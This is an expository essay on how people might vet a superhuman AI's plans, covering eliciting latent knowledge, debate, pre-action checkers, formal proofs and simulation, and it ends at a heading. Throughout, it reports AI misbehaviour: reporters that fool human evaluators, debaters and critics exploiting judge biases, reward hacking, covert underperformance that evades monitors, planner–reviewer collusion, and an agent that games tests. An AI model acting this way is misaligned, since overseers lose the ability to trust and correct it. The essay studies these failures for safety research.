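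Many of the action sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One might let a thief take the diamond while the camera keeps showing a diamond on the pedestal. People would approve this plan because the forecast video looks perfect. But the predictor could hardly have forecast the false picture correctly without representing somewhere that the plan interferes with the camera.

The obvious remedy is to add a "reporter", a second output of the same network that answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. Developers can train it on simple cases where people are sure of the answer, then hope it also answers truthfully in complicated ones. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training might produce.

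- The *direct translator* looks up the answer in the predictor's own picture of the world. If the predictor records what is at every point in space, the translator finds the diamond's position and turns it into words like "in the vault" or "in the thief's bag".
- The *human simulator* works out what a person who saw the actions and the video would believe, and says that.

Both reporters answer every training question correctly, because in the simple cases a person's belief is true. Their answers differ when a plan makes the camera show a diamond that is gone. The translator's answer is that the diamond is gone, and the simulator's is that it is still there. Training that only scores answers gives the translator no advantage. It may even give the simulator a higher score, because the simulator reproduces any mistakes made by the people supplying the answers.

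More cameras would help for a while. Christiano and colleagues don't want to depend on them, because a sufficiently sophisticated plan might deceive every camera, and the AI would still be searching for plans that fool people.

Some proposals try to make training favour the translator. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses rewarding reporters whose answers are harder to predict. The translator's answers vary more than the simulator's, since it says "no" in some cases where the simulator says "yes". But a reporter could earn this reward without being any more truthful, by choosing at random among the situations that fit what a person can see.

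The GPU-burning plan poses the same problem as the vault. A predictor might forecast that every monitoring station will report the chips destroyed and the machines switched off, even though some machines would survive in places without sensors. People could train a reporter on small projects whose outcomes they can inspect, but both kinds of reporter give the same answers in those cases.

Nobody had solved the problem by late 2026, and a recent result limits the possible solutions. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) defines honesty mathematically and considers training methods that do not favour one AI system over another when both perform robustly well. It proves that no such method is certain to produce an honest system, even if people evaluate every answer in training correctly. Such a method might still be likely to produce one, and the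 theorem does not cover methods that favour honest systems on other grounds, such as evidence about their internal workings.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes telling a model during training how good its evaluator is, over a range from poor to good, and later asking it to answer as if for an ideal evaluator. The model would have to extrapolate beyond the best evaluator in its training, and it might instead learn to imitate a very careful human. Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, train models that deliberately answer badly when they infer that the overseer doesn't know the answer, and that resist attempts to elicit it. Researchers can use such models to test whether a method recovers knowledge the model is known to have.

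### Debate and the flaw that nobody can locate

Another approach is debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018. Two AI systems defend opposite answers, and a person or a weaker AI decides which is right. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates how this can save the judge work. One AI writes a large change to a program, and the other says that a certain function returns a wrong value. The first traces through the function to defend it. The second then disputes one step, which calls a library of existing code, until they disagree only about which version of the library is in use. The judge can look that up without understanding the rest of the program.

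Debate works only if the honest debater can find the false step. In an "obfuscated argument", a dishonest debater divides a false claim into many smaller claims so that neither side can tell which is false. Suppose x is the product of two huge primes, and debater A says that x is prime. A quick test shows both debaters that this is false but doesn't reveal the factors. A divides the numbers between 1 and x into intervals and claims that none contains a factor. The rules require B to dispute one interval, but B would have to factor x to pick the right one, and that may take longer than anyone has. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that such arguments emerged naturally in earlier experiments.

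In their protocol, A becomes the prover, which breaks a claim into smaller claims, and B becomes the estimator, which only gives the probability that each is true. The prover then chooses one of the smaller claims and says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low. The process repeats on that claim until a person can judge what is left. The prover earns points for correctly predicting the direction of the estimator's errors.

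If one of ten smaller claims is false and nobody knows which, the estimator can give each a 10% chance of being false. Whichever true claim the prover picks, the estimate is off by only 0.1. If the prover does the same at the next stage, the error falls to about 0.01, so the prover gains almost nothing by hiding the flaw.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two guarantees.

- An honest prover can win against any estimator, provided that it knows the answers to all the smaller claims and that its argument is *stable*.
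- An honest estimator can, on average, keep a dishonest prover from profiting, even if the argument is unstable and full of claims that nobody can settle. It needs somewhat more computation than the prover. The bound on this extra work includes a factor of 2^(3q) for q smaller claims at each stage, or about a billion when q is 10, so each stage must contain few claims.

An argument is stable if small doubts about its parts cause only small doubts about its conclusion. More exactly, if each smaller claim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion must change with probability at most ρε, where ρ is a fixed number. Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. The majority changes only if at least a quarter of the positive studies turn out to be wrong, so ρ is 4.

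The stability requirement seriously restricts arguments about decisive plans. If a plan is safe only when all q of its parts are safe, doubts of ε about each part can add up to qε, so ρ equals q. But Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove a saving over writing out the whole argument only when ρ is much smaller than q. ρ can be lower when an argument has several independent supports. Each of the three arguments about black holes at the Large Hadron Collider was enough on its own, so the conclusion could fail only if all three did, and ρ is 1. When the prover can't find a stable argument, the protocol rejects its claim, even if the claim is true.

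The theorem also assumes that a person answers the last small question correctly. In the software example, that question is which version of a library is in use, which a person can look up. A debate about the GPU-burning plan might come down to whether a particular general would order a counterattack, and breaking that question into parts may not produce one that a person can look up. The estimator's guarantee holds only on average over many questions, but people would carry out a decisive plan only once.

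The first version of the main theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability, and three of the paper's authors found and fixed the error. Ord and colleagues warn about this kind of mistake in arguments for safety, although this one could do no damage.

### Debates with human and weaker AI judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent test of debate with people, and its results give debate some support. The study recruited 507 participants and used Claude Opus 4.5 to argue about little-known developments in science and technology. Judges chose between a true and a false statement, read a short debate and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI adviser argued for one of the statements, true or false, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could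 easily be due to chance. This is a reason not to let a planner be the only one to explain its plan.

Debate clearly helped people correct false beliefs, but their accuracy of 57.6% was not much better than the 50% expected from chance. Groups of human judges with weighted votes reached 65.3%. Results for AI judges were mixed. In one set-up, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the drop was not statistically significant.

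*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for such mixed results. The study paired stronger models with weaker judges on programming and logic problems where every answer could be checked. Adding a critic helped in three of five pairings. In those three, the rate at which the judge approved wrong answers fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the judge rejected right answers about as often as before. The critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tested what the critic said. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did less checking once the critic had spoken. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule. One critique also helped as much as a longer exchange, so the benefit came from the second opinion rather than the back-and-forth.

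The debaters in both of these experiments had not been trained to win. Training matters because it rewards debaters for exploiting the judge's mistakes. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on mathematics problems, using the verdicts of a weaker judge model as the reward. Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic that earned points whenever the judge rejected a solution, accuracy peaked at 74.7% instead of 72.6% and stayed near its peak for much longer.

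The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early trials it wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won almost every time, whether or not the solution was right, because the judge was biased towards long answers. Kenton and colleagues stopped this by limiting critiques to 150 words, but the limit also keeps a critic from explaining a complicated flaw properly. They think debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. They could see the problem because they knew the right answers, but someone training critics of decisive plans would have no such answers to check the verdicts against.

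### Checking an agent's actions before it takes them

Some automated checkers already review what AI agents are about to do. In tests, the agents handle tasks such as managing files or sending payments, usually in simulated software.

*LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 328 simulated cases in which an agent had done something risky. Asked whether the action was risky, every model answered yes more than 98% of the time when the case was described in general terms. When given the detailed records of the same cases, the models recognised the risk in only 60% to 88% of them. All the cases were risky, so a model that always answered yes would have scored 100%, and the figures don't measure false alarms.

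Tang and colleagues then added a checker that first restated each situation in general terms. Agents acted completely safely in 5% to 26% of cases without the checker and in 45% to 80% with it, as judged by another language model. The checker used the same underlying model as the agent, so a review can help even when the reviewer is no more capable than the agent. Even in the best result, one case in five was not completely safe, though the models were much weaker than those of late 2026.

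A more recent checker looks for evidence against an action. *Action Verification Through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (Oh, Heo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to split a dinner bill among the people who attended. The agent confirms the amount and the guest list but misses a message in which one guest cancelled. The paper's system, BlackSwan, first states what the action should achieve, then lists specific ways it could be wrong, and only then looks for evidence. It writes the list first because a model that lists and investigates possible errors at the same time tends to list those it can easily dismiss.

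On difficult tasks in a set of simulated apps, an agent using the BlackSwan checker succeeded 84.7% of the time, compared with 58.4% without a checker. Oh and colleagues also compared BlackSwan with ACCORD, a checker that looks for evidence supporting an action and approves by default. The table gives the share of actions that each checker rejected.

| Checker | Final action, failed tasks | Final action, successful tasks | All checked actions |
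|---|---|---|---|
| BlackSwan | 20.7% | 2.9% | 54.4% |
| ACCORD | 1.8% | 4.1% | 8.4% |

At the last step, BlackSwan raised few false alarms but let through the final action in about four out of five tasks that failed. This figure understates how much BlackSwan catches overall, because it covers only the failures that remained after many earlier mistakes had been corrected. The most common remaining error was an omission, such as a payment the agent never made. A checker of proposed actions can easily miss omissions because there is no action to examine. A plan that lacks a necessary safeguard could get through in the same way.

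How BlackSwan handles doubts it can't resolve is a bigger obstacle to using it on decisive plans. If a doubt depends on what will happen when the agent acts, the system marks it as "deferred" and lets the action go ahead. This is sensible for a simulated payment. But acting is also the only way to fully resolve doubts about whether a government would retaliate, or whether tiny machines would stop when told to. A checker would approve the plan if it deferred these doubts, but might never approve anything if it treated them as objections. The simulated apps also contain most of the facts the checker needs, and it can look them up without changing anything.

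These agents made honest mistakes, but reviewers may do worse when a model holds back effort. OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) that its monitors mostly failed to detect when a model did poor work on safety research without saying so.

### Whether planner and reviewer would cooperate

All these arrangements assume that the reviewer will report a flaw if it finds one. In point 35 of *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues that sufficiently advanced systems might agree to deceive people instead. He imagines one AI that designs molecular machines and secretly wants to fill the universe with staples, and another that checks the designs and secretly wants paperclips. The designer commits to giving half the universe to any checker that approves its design. If the checker can verify this commitment by reasoning about the designer's code, it does better by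 approving the design than by reporting the danger. People can't join the deal because they can't verify such a commitment.

Yudkowsky also gives a version that needs no unusual decision theory, in which the superintelligence hidden in the machines' design would divide the universe between the two AI systems. The checker could see this in the code, but people could not.

The argument applies only to a reviewer that understands the design far better than people do, wants something the deal would provide, and expects the designer to keep its side. A weak model that compares a payment with a guest list can't meet these conditions. But a reviewer capable enough to judge a decisive plan might, which makes the objection most serious where people need the most help. In Christiano's arrangement, the planner and supervisor wouldn't even need a deal, because they share a network. One of the two main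 dangers he names in this arrangement is a model that earns high ratings only until it can pursue its own aims. If the network had such aims, both planner and supervisor could serve them.

In *Applying superintelligence without collusion* (2022), Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on molecular machines, proposes using many AI systems, some competing to propose solutions and others competing to criticise them. He rejects the idea that advanced AI systems would inevitably act as one. A conspiracy to deceive people is fragile if a single participant can expose it. People can make such a conspiracy harder to form by using systems with different training and different knowledge, and by keeping them from communicating or remembering earlier rounds.

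Suppose each critic finds the flaw in 20% of harmful plans and wrongly objects to 3% of harmless ones, rates similar to BlackSwan's. If the critics' verdicts are independent, 89% of harmful plans and 26% of harmless ones will draw an objection from at least one of ten critics. With fifty critics, the figures rise to over 99.99% and 78%.

The assumption that critics err independently is doubtful, as it was for repeated attempts to pass a single checker. If no current model can detect the flaw in half of all harmful plans, fifty critics will catch at most half of those plans. Most developers train on much of the same human writing, so different companies' models may well share such blind spots. Diversity does seem to matter in other settings. When Carro and colleagues had similar judges discuss a question, correct minorities gave way more often than incorrect ones, but the pattern reversed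 in diverse groups.

People could test for collusion by planting flaws in plans, as in Leike's experiments with summaries, and checking which critics report them. This would expose critics that approve everything. A critic that could tell planted flaws from real ones might still report only the planted ones, so the planted flaws would have to be as subtle as those a capable planner would introduce.

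With fifty critics, people would receive objections to most plans, including most of the harmless ones, and would have to decide which were sound. That is manageable if each objection points to something people can check, such as a line of code or a temperature. But if one persuasive critic says the plan will start a war in ten years and another says it won't, people still have to judge consequences they cannot foresee.

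## Proving that a plan is safe

If the planner could prove that its plan is harmless, people would not have to decide which critic is more persuasive. The planner would submit a formal proof with the plan, and a simple program would check every step of the proof. The program would have no aims, so it could not make a deal with the planner, as Yudkowsky fears a reviewer might, and eloquence would not affect the result. The difficulty is specifying what the proof must show.

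### How a computer checks a proof

A formal proof starts from definitions and axioms (statements that mathematicians accept without proof), and every later step must follow from earlier ones by a fixed rule. For example, a number is even if it equals k + k for some whole number k. To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, the prover writes them as k + k and m + m, then rearranges their sum into (k + m) + (k + m), which has the required form. The checker compares each rearrangement with the accepted rules of addition. If a step breaks a rule, the checker rejects the proof, regardless of who wrote it or why.

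Finding a proof can mean searching through exponentially many strings of symbols, but checking one takes a single pass. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) mentions a checker that is only 300 lines of Python and takes time proportional to the length of the proof. If a claim like "this plan has no catastrophic side effect" has a proof that is short enough to check, the proof can serve as a certificate for the claim. Such claims otherwise tend to lack one.

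Many mathematicians now use Lean, a programming language in which people and AI systems write formal proofs. A small part of Lean, called the kernel, checks the proofs. Like any software, the kernel can contain bugs. But programmers have written versions of it in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to be present in another, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains.

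### Seventeen million lines that nobody had read

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with Claude, the company's AI. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean in more than 175,000 files. According to IT之家's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%*, only one of those files contained any comments.

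The Lean community and the maintainers of Mathlib, Lean's library of mathematics, certified the proof the next day. Their joint statement, which the Chinese news site IT之家 reprinted in *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026), gives four reasons.

1. The statement of the hypothesis is correct. It comes from Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
2. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors and obtained the same exported proof.
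3. The code proves that statement and not a lookalike. Volunteers put the statement in a separate file that uses only Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed the match.
4. Several checkers accepted the proof, including Lean's official kernel. Two of the others come with their own formal proof, which relies on set theory, that they cannot accept a false one. All of them read an inert copy, so malicious code in the original files could not have affected them.

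ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* describes further checks documented by Andrew Sutherland of MIT. In one, someone rebuilt the project on a machine with no network connection and got the same file of more than 61 billion bytes. The mathematician Daniel Litt called the proof "exceedingly likely to be correct" and added that no human yet understood it.

On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic published two shorter versions, one of them with about 76,000 lines. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo finished checking that version a day later. The original took 21 hours to compile, and the short one takes only an hour or two. Rubinstein has begun to explain the ideas in ordinary mathematical prose, but the draft of 22 November ran to 265 pages and was incomplete. People could therefore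 be sure of the result well before they understood why it was true, and the user of a superhuman planner would need to be sure of a plan's safety in the same way.

### What people still have to vet

Someone who relies on the Riemann proof has to trust the theorem's statement, the definitions it uses, and the checker, but doesn't have to read the 17 million lines.

The Riemann hypothesis is short to state. The zeta function assigns a complex number to each complex number except 1, and the hypothesis is that every input where the function equals zero, other than the negative even integers, has real part 1/2. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the project that built the necessary theory in Mathlib and included a formal statement of the hypothesis.

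Someone could easily prove a different statement from the one they claim to have proved, by mistake or on purpose. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that anyone can write down a complicated statement and name it "TheRiemannHypothesis". Someone could also redefine the whole numbers so that a statement looks like Fermat's Last Theorem but isn't, or add a false axiom. The Lean proof assistant has a command that lists the axioms behind a theorem, and a sound proof should use none beyond the three standard ones.

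In September 2026, that command exposed a false proof. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a few lines of code that Lean marked as a correct proof of the theorem. The code exploits a function that extracts part of a text. When a program requests one byte at an extremely distant position, the function's logical definition returns an empty text, but its compiled version returned the whole text. These results contradict each other, and any statement can be proved from a contradiction. The code used an optional shortcut that relies on compiled programs, which appeared in the list as a fourth axiom, so the kernel was not at fault. The Lean team merged a first fix in about three hours, and a contributor removed the remaining mismatch five days after the report.

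The security company found the flaw while testing a code-review method with GPT-5.6, so a capable planner could presumably find such flaws too. A checker of decisive plans would need to accept only the standard axioms and run several kernels written by different people. This is little work compared with judging the plan itself.

### World model, specification and verifier

A theorem about a plan, unlike one about prime numbers, needs a description of the world. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues propose an approach with three parts. A world model mathematically predicts what the AI's actions will lead to. A specification defines which of those results are acceptable. A verifier provides a proof, or another auditable guarantee, that the AI meets the specification according to the world model.

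For a plan, the verifier might have to establish that

P_M(the plan violates the specification) ≤ ε for every model M in the set 𝓜.

Here ε is the risk that people will accept. The set 𝓜 contains several rival models, because nobody knows which one is right.

Suppose three models of a swarm of tiny machines put the chance that it fails to switch off at 0.2%, 0.5% and 3%, and people will accept a risk of at most 1%. If they think the models are 90%, 9% and 1% likely to be right, the average risk is about 0.26%, and the plan passes. It fails under a stricter rule that every model must put the risk within the limit, because the third model puts it at 3%. The stricter rule protects people who are wrong to think the third model unlikely, but each pessimistic model they add may exclude plans that would have been safe.

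### A plan's route through the Open Agency Architecture

Dalrymple had already sketched how people might use such proofs for a decisive plan. In *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, written under the name davidad, he looked for an AI system that would help people end the "acute risk period" ethically, without creating a worse danger. He has since called the draft largely outdated, but it is unusually specific about what would have to be true for the approach to work. *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, a longer explanation by Kolly and Segerie that he proofread, fills in many details. A plan to disable the world's AI chips would go through roughly these stages.

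1. AI systems called modellers turn scientific knowledge into a formal world model, which people review line by line. The model works at several scales. It includes chemistry if a robot is doing a chemical experiment, but usually not if the robot is only crossing a room.
2. Other AI systems, called elicitors, help people express their requirements in the model's language. Some of them search for imagined futures that satisfy every requirement so far and that people would still hate, which tells people what they forgot.
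3. Training inside the world model produces a policy, a rule that chooses an action for each situation. This amounts to a contingent plan. A verified simulator looks for ways the policy could go wrong.
4. A model checker, a program that examines a system's possible behaviour, tries to prove that the policy stays within the limits in every model in the set.
5. A bargaining procedure chooses among the policies on behalf of the groups involved, and their representatives decide whether to use the result.
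6. The chosen policy delegates small tasks to narrower systems, all with time limits. Kolly and Segerie give a week for the main policy and a minute for the narrow ones as examples, although Dalrymple also considers several decades for the main one.

Dalrymple's four assumptions include two hypotheses about sufficiency. The *scientific sufficiency* hypothesis is that people can build a world model that is broad and accurate enough to end the danger, and that they can understand it as well as they understand existing science. The *deontic sufficiency* hypothesis is that people can find a set of measurable features such that humanity is very probably safe if all of them stay near zero, and that a real plan can keep them there.

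The *model-checking feasibility* hypothesis concerns the proof. AI may speed up the model checker but must not affect whether its verdict is right. Kolly and Segerie report that researchers could verify networks of about a hundred neurons in 2017 and a million in 2022, but that model checkers for systems trained by trial and error still worked only in simple environments. Littman and colleagues' results also apply here, since computing the exact risk of even a short plan may be infeasible. A proof can sometimes avoid that calculation by relying on a rule that holds on every branch.

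The last assumption, the *time-bounded optimization* thesis, is that developers can train capable systems to finish by a deadline without making lasting changes that people cannot reverse. One way to do this is to make the reward negative after the deadline.

Dalrymple thinks that if any of these assumptions is false, people will find out before they use the system, and the project will be a flop instead of a catastrophe. This is convincing for model checking, because if the checker cannot find a proof, nobody receives one, but it is less convincing for the world model. If the model leaves out how a government would respond to losing its chips, the checker can still complete the proof, and the proof will not reveal the omission.

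### From the architecture to a funded programme

Dalrymple later directed Safeguarded AI, a programme of ARIA, a research funding agency set up by the British government. ARIA (2024) said the programme would combine scientific world models with mathematical proofs to give AI systems the kind of assurance people expect from nuclear power and passenger aviation. One possible use was the electricity grid, which cost £7 billion to balance in 2022/3. Ammann writes in the programme's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, that the original thesis aimed to show that frontier AI could bring economic benefits in business and safety-critical fields.

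The programme has narrowed. It had planned to choose a team to develop the machine learning for the whole workflow, but Dalrymple told ARIA (2025) that such a team now seemed much less valuable because many of the necessary AI capabilities would soon be developed without it. ARIA cancelled the selection and moved its effort to the programme's tools for mathematical assurance.

By 2026, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page described the programme's aims as building a broader set of these tools and demonstrating their value in cybersecurity. Nora Ammann had become director, with Dalrymple as technical adviser. ARIA also expected early work on microelectronics and planned to develop its existing tools into open infrastructure. The programme's main product so far is therefore a set of tools. Cybersecurity and chip design are good places to test them because engineers can describe programs and circuits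 exactly. Success in these fields would be little evidence for the scientific sufficiency hypothesis, since neither requires a model of how governments behave.

### Is proof the only path?

Tegmark and Omohundro go further than Dalrymple and argue that proof is the only way to guarantee safe, controlled artificial general intelligence. No system, however intelligent, can prove a falsehood or do what is provably impossible. They expect malicious AI systems to find and exploit the weaknesses of any system that nobody can prove safe.

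They would therefore build the requirement for proof into machines. Graphics processors would run only programs that come with a proof of compliance, and machines that make DNA would operate only with a proof of safety. A terrorist group that wanted to use AI to make a virus and spread it by drone would face such a requirement when it tried to design the virus, make it in the laboratory and fly the drones.

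The argument is strong where it concerns trust in the prover, as the Riemann proof illustrates. But a proof rules something out only for the system as described. Engineers can prove that a chip's circuit design rejects unapproved programs, but if their description leaves out voltage, an attacker may still get one to run by disturbing the chip's voltage. The danger from malicious AI is also a reason to want a proof, but it isn't evidence that one is available.

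Tegmark and Omohundro suggest starting with easier problems before "worrying about how to formally specify complex requirements such as 'don't drive humanity extinct'". One of their examples is a computer that nobody can enter without valid credentials. This order is sensible, and success would make it harder to steal a dangerous AI. But they also want AI systems to prove that each biochemical they design is safe for humans, which is more like the complex requirements they postpone than like the requirement for valid credentials.

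### "Disable every large AI chip and harm nobody"

This sentence cannot be used as a specification until somebody has defined most of its words. The last column of the table lists plans that would satisfy a poor definition.

| Term | What someone has to decide | A plan that would pass |
|---|---|---|
| Large AI chip | Which speed, memory or purpose makes a chip count | Leave a million chips just below the limit |
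| Disable | Whether owners may be able to repair or replace the chip | Switch every chip off for one night |
| Harm | Whether lost income or delayed medical care counts, or only death and injury | Shut down a hospital's computers without touching a patient |
| Nobody | Whether to include soldiers, or people born later | Damage the health of the next generation |
| Period | When to start and stop counting | Release a poison that acts the day after |
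| Causal routes | Whether to count effects that pass through other people's decisions | Provoke a war in which the machines themselves hurt no one |

The rule "harm nobody" is difficult to apply even with perfect definitions. An operation that affects most of the world will change when people travel and which hospitals have working equipment, so somebody will die who would otherwise have lived. A strict rule would therefore reject every plan of this kind. A looser rule might forbid raising anyone's chance of death by more than one in a million. With about 8 billion people, that still permits around 8,000 extra deaths. Limiting the total number of deaths instead would let a plan kill some people as long as it saved others.

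The words "extra" and "otherwise" also need definitions, because their meaning depends on what would happen without the plan. People consider a decisive plan because they fear an AI catastrophe. If the scenario without the plan includes that catastrophe, almost any plan with survivors counts as an improvement, but if the scenario excludes it, the specification omits the reason for having a plan.

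The Riemann hypothesis has none of these problems. Mathematicians agreed long ago on what a complex number and a zero are, a few specialists can confirm that the Lean version matches the original statement, and no event can make the statement out of date.

Software is somewhere in between. *Lean* (de Moura, 2026) describes how a general-purpose AI rewrote zlib, a data compression program, and proved that compressing any data smaller than 1,073,741,824 bytes and then decompressing it gives back the original, at every compression level. The theorem is precise, but a compressor and decompressor that both left the data unchanged would also satisfy it. The theorem alone therefore doesn't ensure that the data gets smaller, though a zlib user would notice at once if it didn't.

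### Between intent and requirements, and between model and world

*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) names these sources of error. In one case, an AI agent had to speed up a program that stores values and returns them on request. Its version was six times faster and passed every correctness test. But the test values were predictable, and the agent's version regenerated them instead of storing them.

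Two things had gone wrong. Nobody had written down that the program must store the values it receives, because this seemed too obvious. Krentsel and colleagues use the term *requirement gap* for the difference between what people want and what they have written down. The tests also used predictable values, while real users store all kinds of values. This is a *model gap*, a difference between the real world and the model of it. An *evaluation gap* occurs when a checker accepts something that breaks the written requirements even within the model. A sound proof closes the evaluation gap completely but does not change the other two.

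If the chip specification doesn't count deaths in a war, it has a requirement gap. Suppose someone adds those deaths to the specification, but the world model wrongly predicts that no government will retaliate. The requirement gap is now smaller, but the plan can still cause the same war because of the model gap.

Krentsel and colleagues argue that nobody can generally certify that either gap is closed in an open, changing world. People often recognise bad behaviour more easily than they can state the rule against it, and they discover what they want by watching a system work. Someone may, for example, realise that human approval is needed only after an AI pays its first refund of more than $1,000. A list of every condition that might matter would be a perfect model of the world. Extra AI reviewers don't solve this if they all work from the same incomplete documents.

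Their remedy is to keep narrowing the gaps after a system is in use. People limit the damage it can do, collect evidence of misbehaviour, correct the requirements or the model, and run the proof again. This is good advice for software, but a pivotal act may leave no chance to revise anything.

### Rough limits, cautious models and small domains

One commenter on Dalrymple's draft objects that people have no formal specification in their heads and judge formal statements poorly, even ones only a few hundred lines long. The commenter asks why people shouldn't simply rely on informal judgement, since they would need it anyway. A defender of the approach replies that informal judgement is inconsistent, and that the specification need not capture everything people value. It only has to imply that some of the worst outcomes are limited and that everyone keeps some minimum, much as laws draw clear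 lines around a few definite wrongs.

Another point in the reply is that at least three people have reviewed each of the several billion lines of Google's code. That is reasonable evidence that people can review formal text on a huge scale. But Google's programmers can also run their code, see what breaks and fix it.

Kolly and Segerie report that Dalrymple illustrates a rough limit with hearing, which people can protect by keeping sound below 80 decibels, without understanding music. The Los Alamos physicists used the same kind of reasoning about the atmosphere. The decibel limit works because one measurable quantity accounts for most of the ways sound injures ears. A specification could probably limit heat, radiation and known poisons in this way.

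For other harms, Dalrymple hopes to require that a plan not violate the boundaries that separate living things from their surroundings, as skin does. This covers a bullet or a virus fairly well. Deception is harder, because a harmful lie enters through the ears just as a truthful warning does. Kolly and Segerie mention "a very persuasive chatbot" as one possible route to ending the danger. They also caution that limits good enough for a few weeks could be risky over decades.

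The set of models is meant to guard against mistakes about the world. A commenter on Dalrymple's draft gives the example of putting two nearly identical strawberries on a plate without causing any other large-scale effect. The hope is that whatever trick a hostile AI tries to hide, at least one model will predict its result and so prevent the AI from proving the theorem, while sensible policies still pass. The commenter thinks much of the proposal depends on finding a set with both properties, and that a small example ought to be possible first. The commenter also notes that the search for a policy will put adversarial pressure on the theorem.

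Kolly and Segerie add that the method helps with possibilities that people know about but can't assign a probability to. It doesn't help with possibilities that nobody has considered, such as most of the surprises in biological weed control.

The most convincing reply is to limit the proof to a small physical domain. In an electricity grid, engineers know the equations, can require that no cable carries more than its rated load, and can quickly find out from instruments whether the model is wrong. Some parts of a decisive plan might be suitable for this kind of proof too. The planner could perhaps prove that a machine's control program never makes more than a fixed number of copies, or that it cuts the power after thirty days. Such proofs would be useful, but they wouldn't cover what happens between countries after the machines have done their work. They would also leave open whether anything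 provable in this way could be decisive.

### What changes when proofs are cheap

In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro divided the work into four steps: discovering useful methods, writing the specification, generating a program that meets it, and generating the proof. They called the last two steps the really hard ones. They wanted to keep humans in charge of the specification, with AI assistance.

AI systems now do much of that hard part. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that dozens of Claude agents wrote a complete, 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had led a human effort to do the same since 2024. In *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero (2026) used AI systems to prove that cryptographic code in real use meets its specification.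 The kernel checks each proof, so a mistake or a lie by the AI can't get a false theorem accepted. But other tools first have to translate the code into Lean, and the proof is about the translation, so a translation error would be a model gap.

If a planner can produce proofs easily, people don't have to find them, and because the kernel checks each proof, they don't have to trust whoever found it. People could therefore reject any component that comes without a proof and expect a capable planner to supply one in days. Someone must still write the specification and the world model, or at least vet them. Mistakes there become more serious when proofs are easy to produce, because the planner can test more plans against the same specification, which increases the selection pressure towards plans that exploit those mistakes.

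After the Riemann proof, Yudkowsky wrote that the methods behind it should make AI "very good at anything you can definitely test" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). Compliance with a written specification can be tested in this way. People could make the specification harder to exploit by keeping some requirements from the planner and asking a separate AI to prove afterwards that the plan meets them. This would catch plans that violate a hidden requirement, as long as the planner couldn't guess it or learn it from repeated rejections. It would not catch a harm that nobody had thought to write down.

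## Testing a plan in simulation

People watching a simulation may notice a harm that nobody thought to write down. A computer can also simulate the world with and without the plan, a comparison that nobody can make in reality.

A test in simulation goes roughly like this.

1. People estimate the starting state of the world, x₀.
2. Software turns the plan into a rule that gives an action for every situation the run might reach.
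3. The world model calculates each new state from the last state and the action taken: xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, aₜ).
4. The computer repeats the run from many slightly different starting states, with the plan and without it. Forecasters call such a set of runs an ensemble.
5. People, or other programs, inspect the outcomes.

Suppose the plan is to release tiny machines that copy themselves and then destroy graphics processors, and none of 1,000 simulated runs ends in disaster. That gives about 95% confidence that fewer than 0.3% of such runs would end in disaster, since 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05. But that figure applies only to the simulation, and the world can differ from the simulation in several ways.

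- *Wrong starting data.* The list of places where the chips are leaves out a thousand buildings.
- *Wrong equations.* In the model the machines double in number each generation, but real ones multiply by 2.2. After 20 generations there are 6.7 times as many as the model predicts.
- *Something missing.* The model contains no governments, so nobody retaliates in any run.

By varying the starting state, people can learn how much an error in the data would matter, as long as they vary the right data. This can't reveal a faulty growth rate in the model, because every run uses the same rate, and a thousand runs may give nearly the same wrong answer. Comparing the model with a second one might reveal the fault, if its builders made different choices. But if both models leave out governments, the comparison won't reveal that, and someone has to notice the omission without the computer.

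### A volcano and a hurricane season

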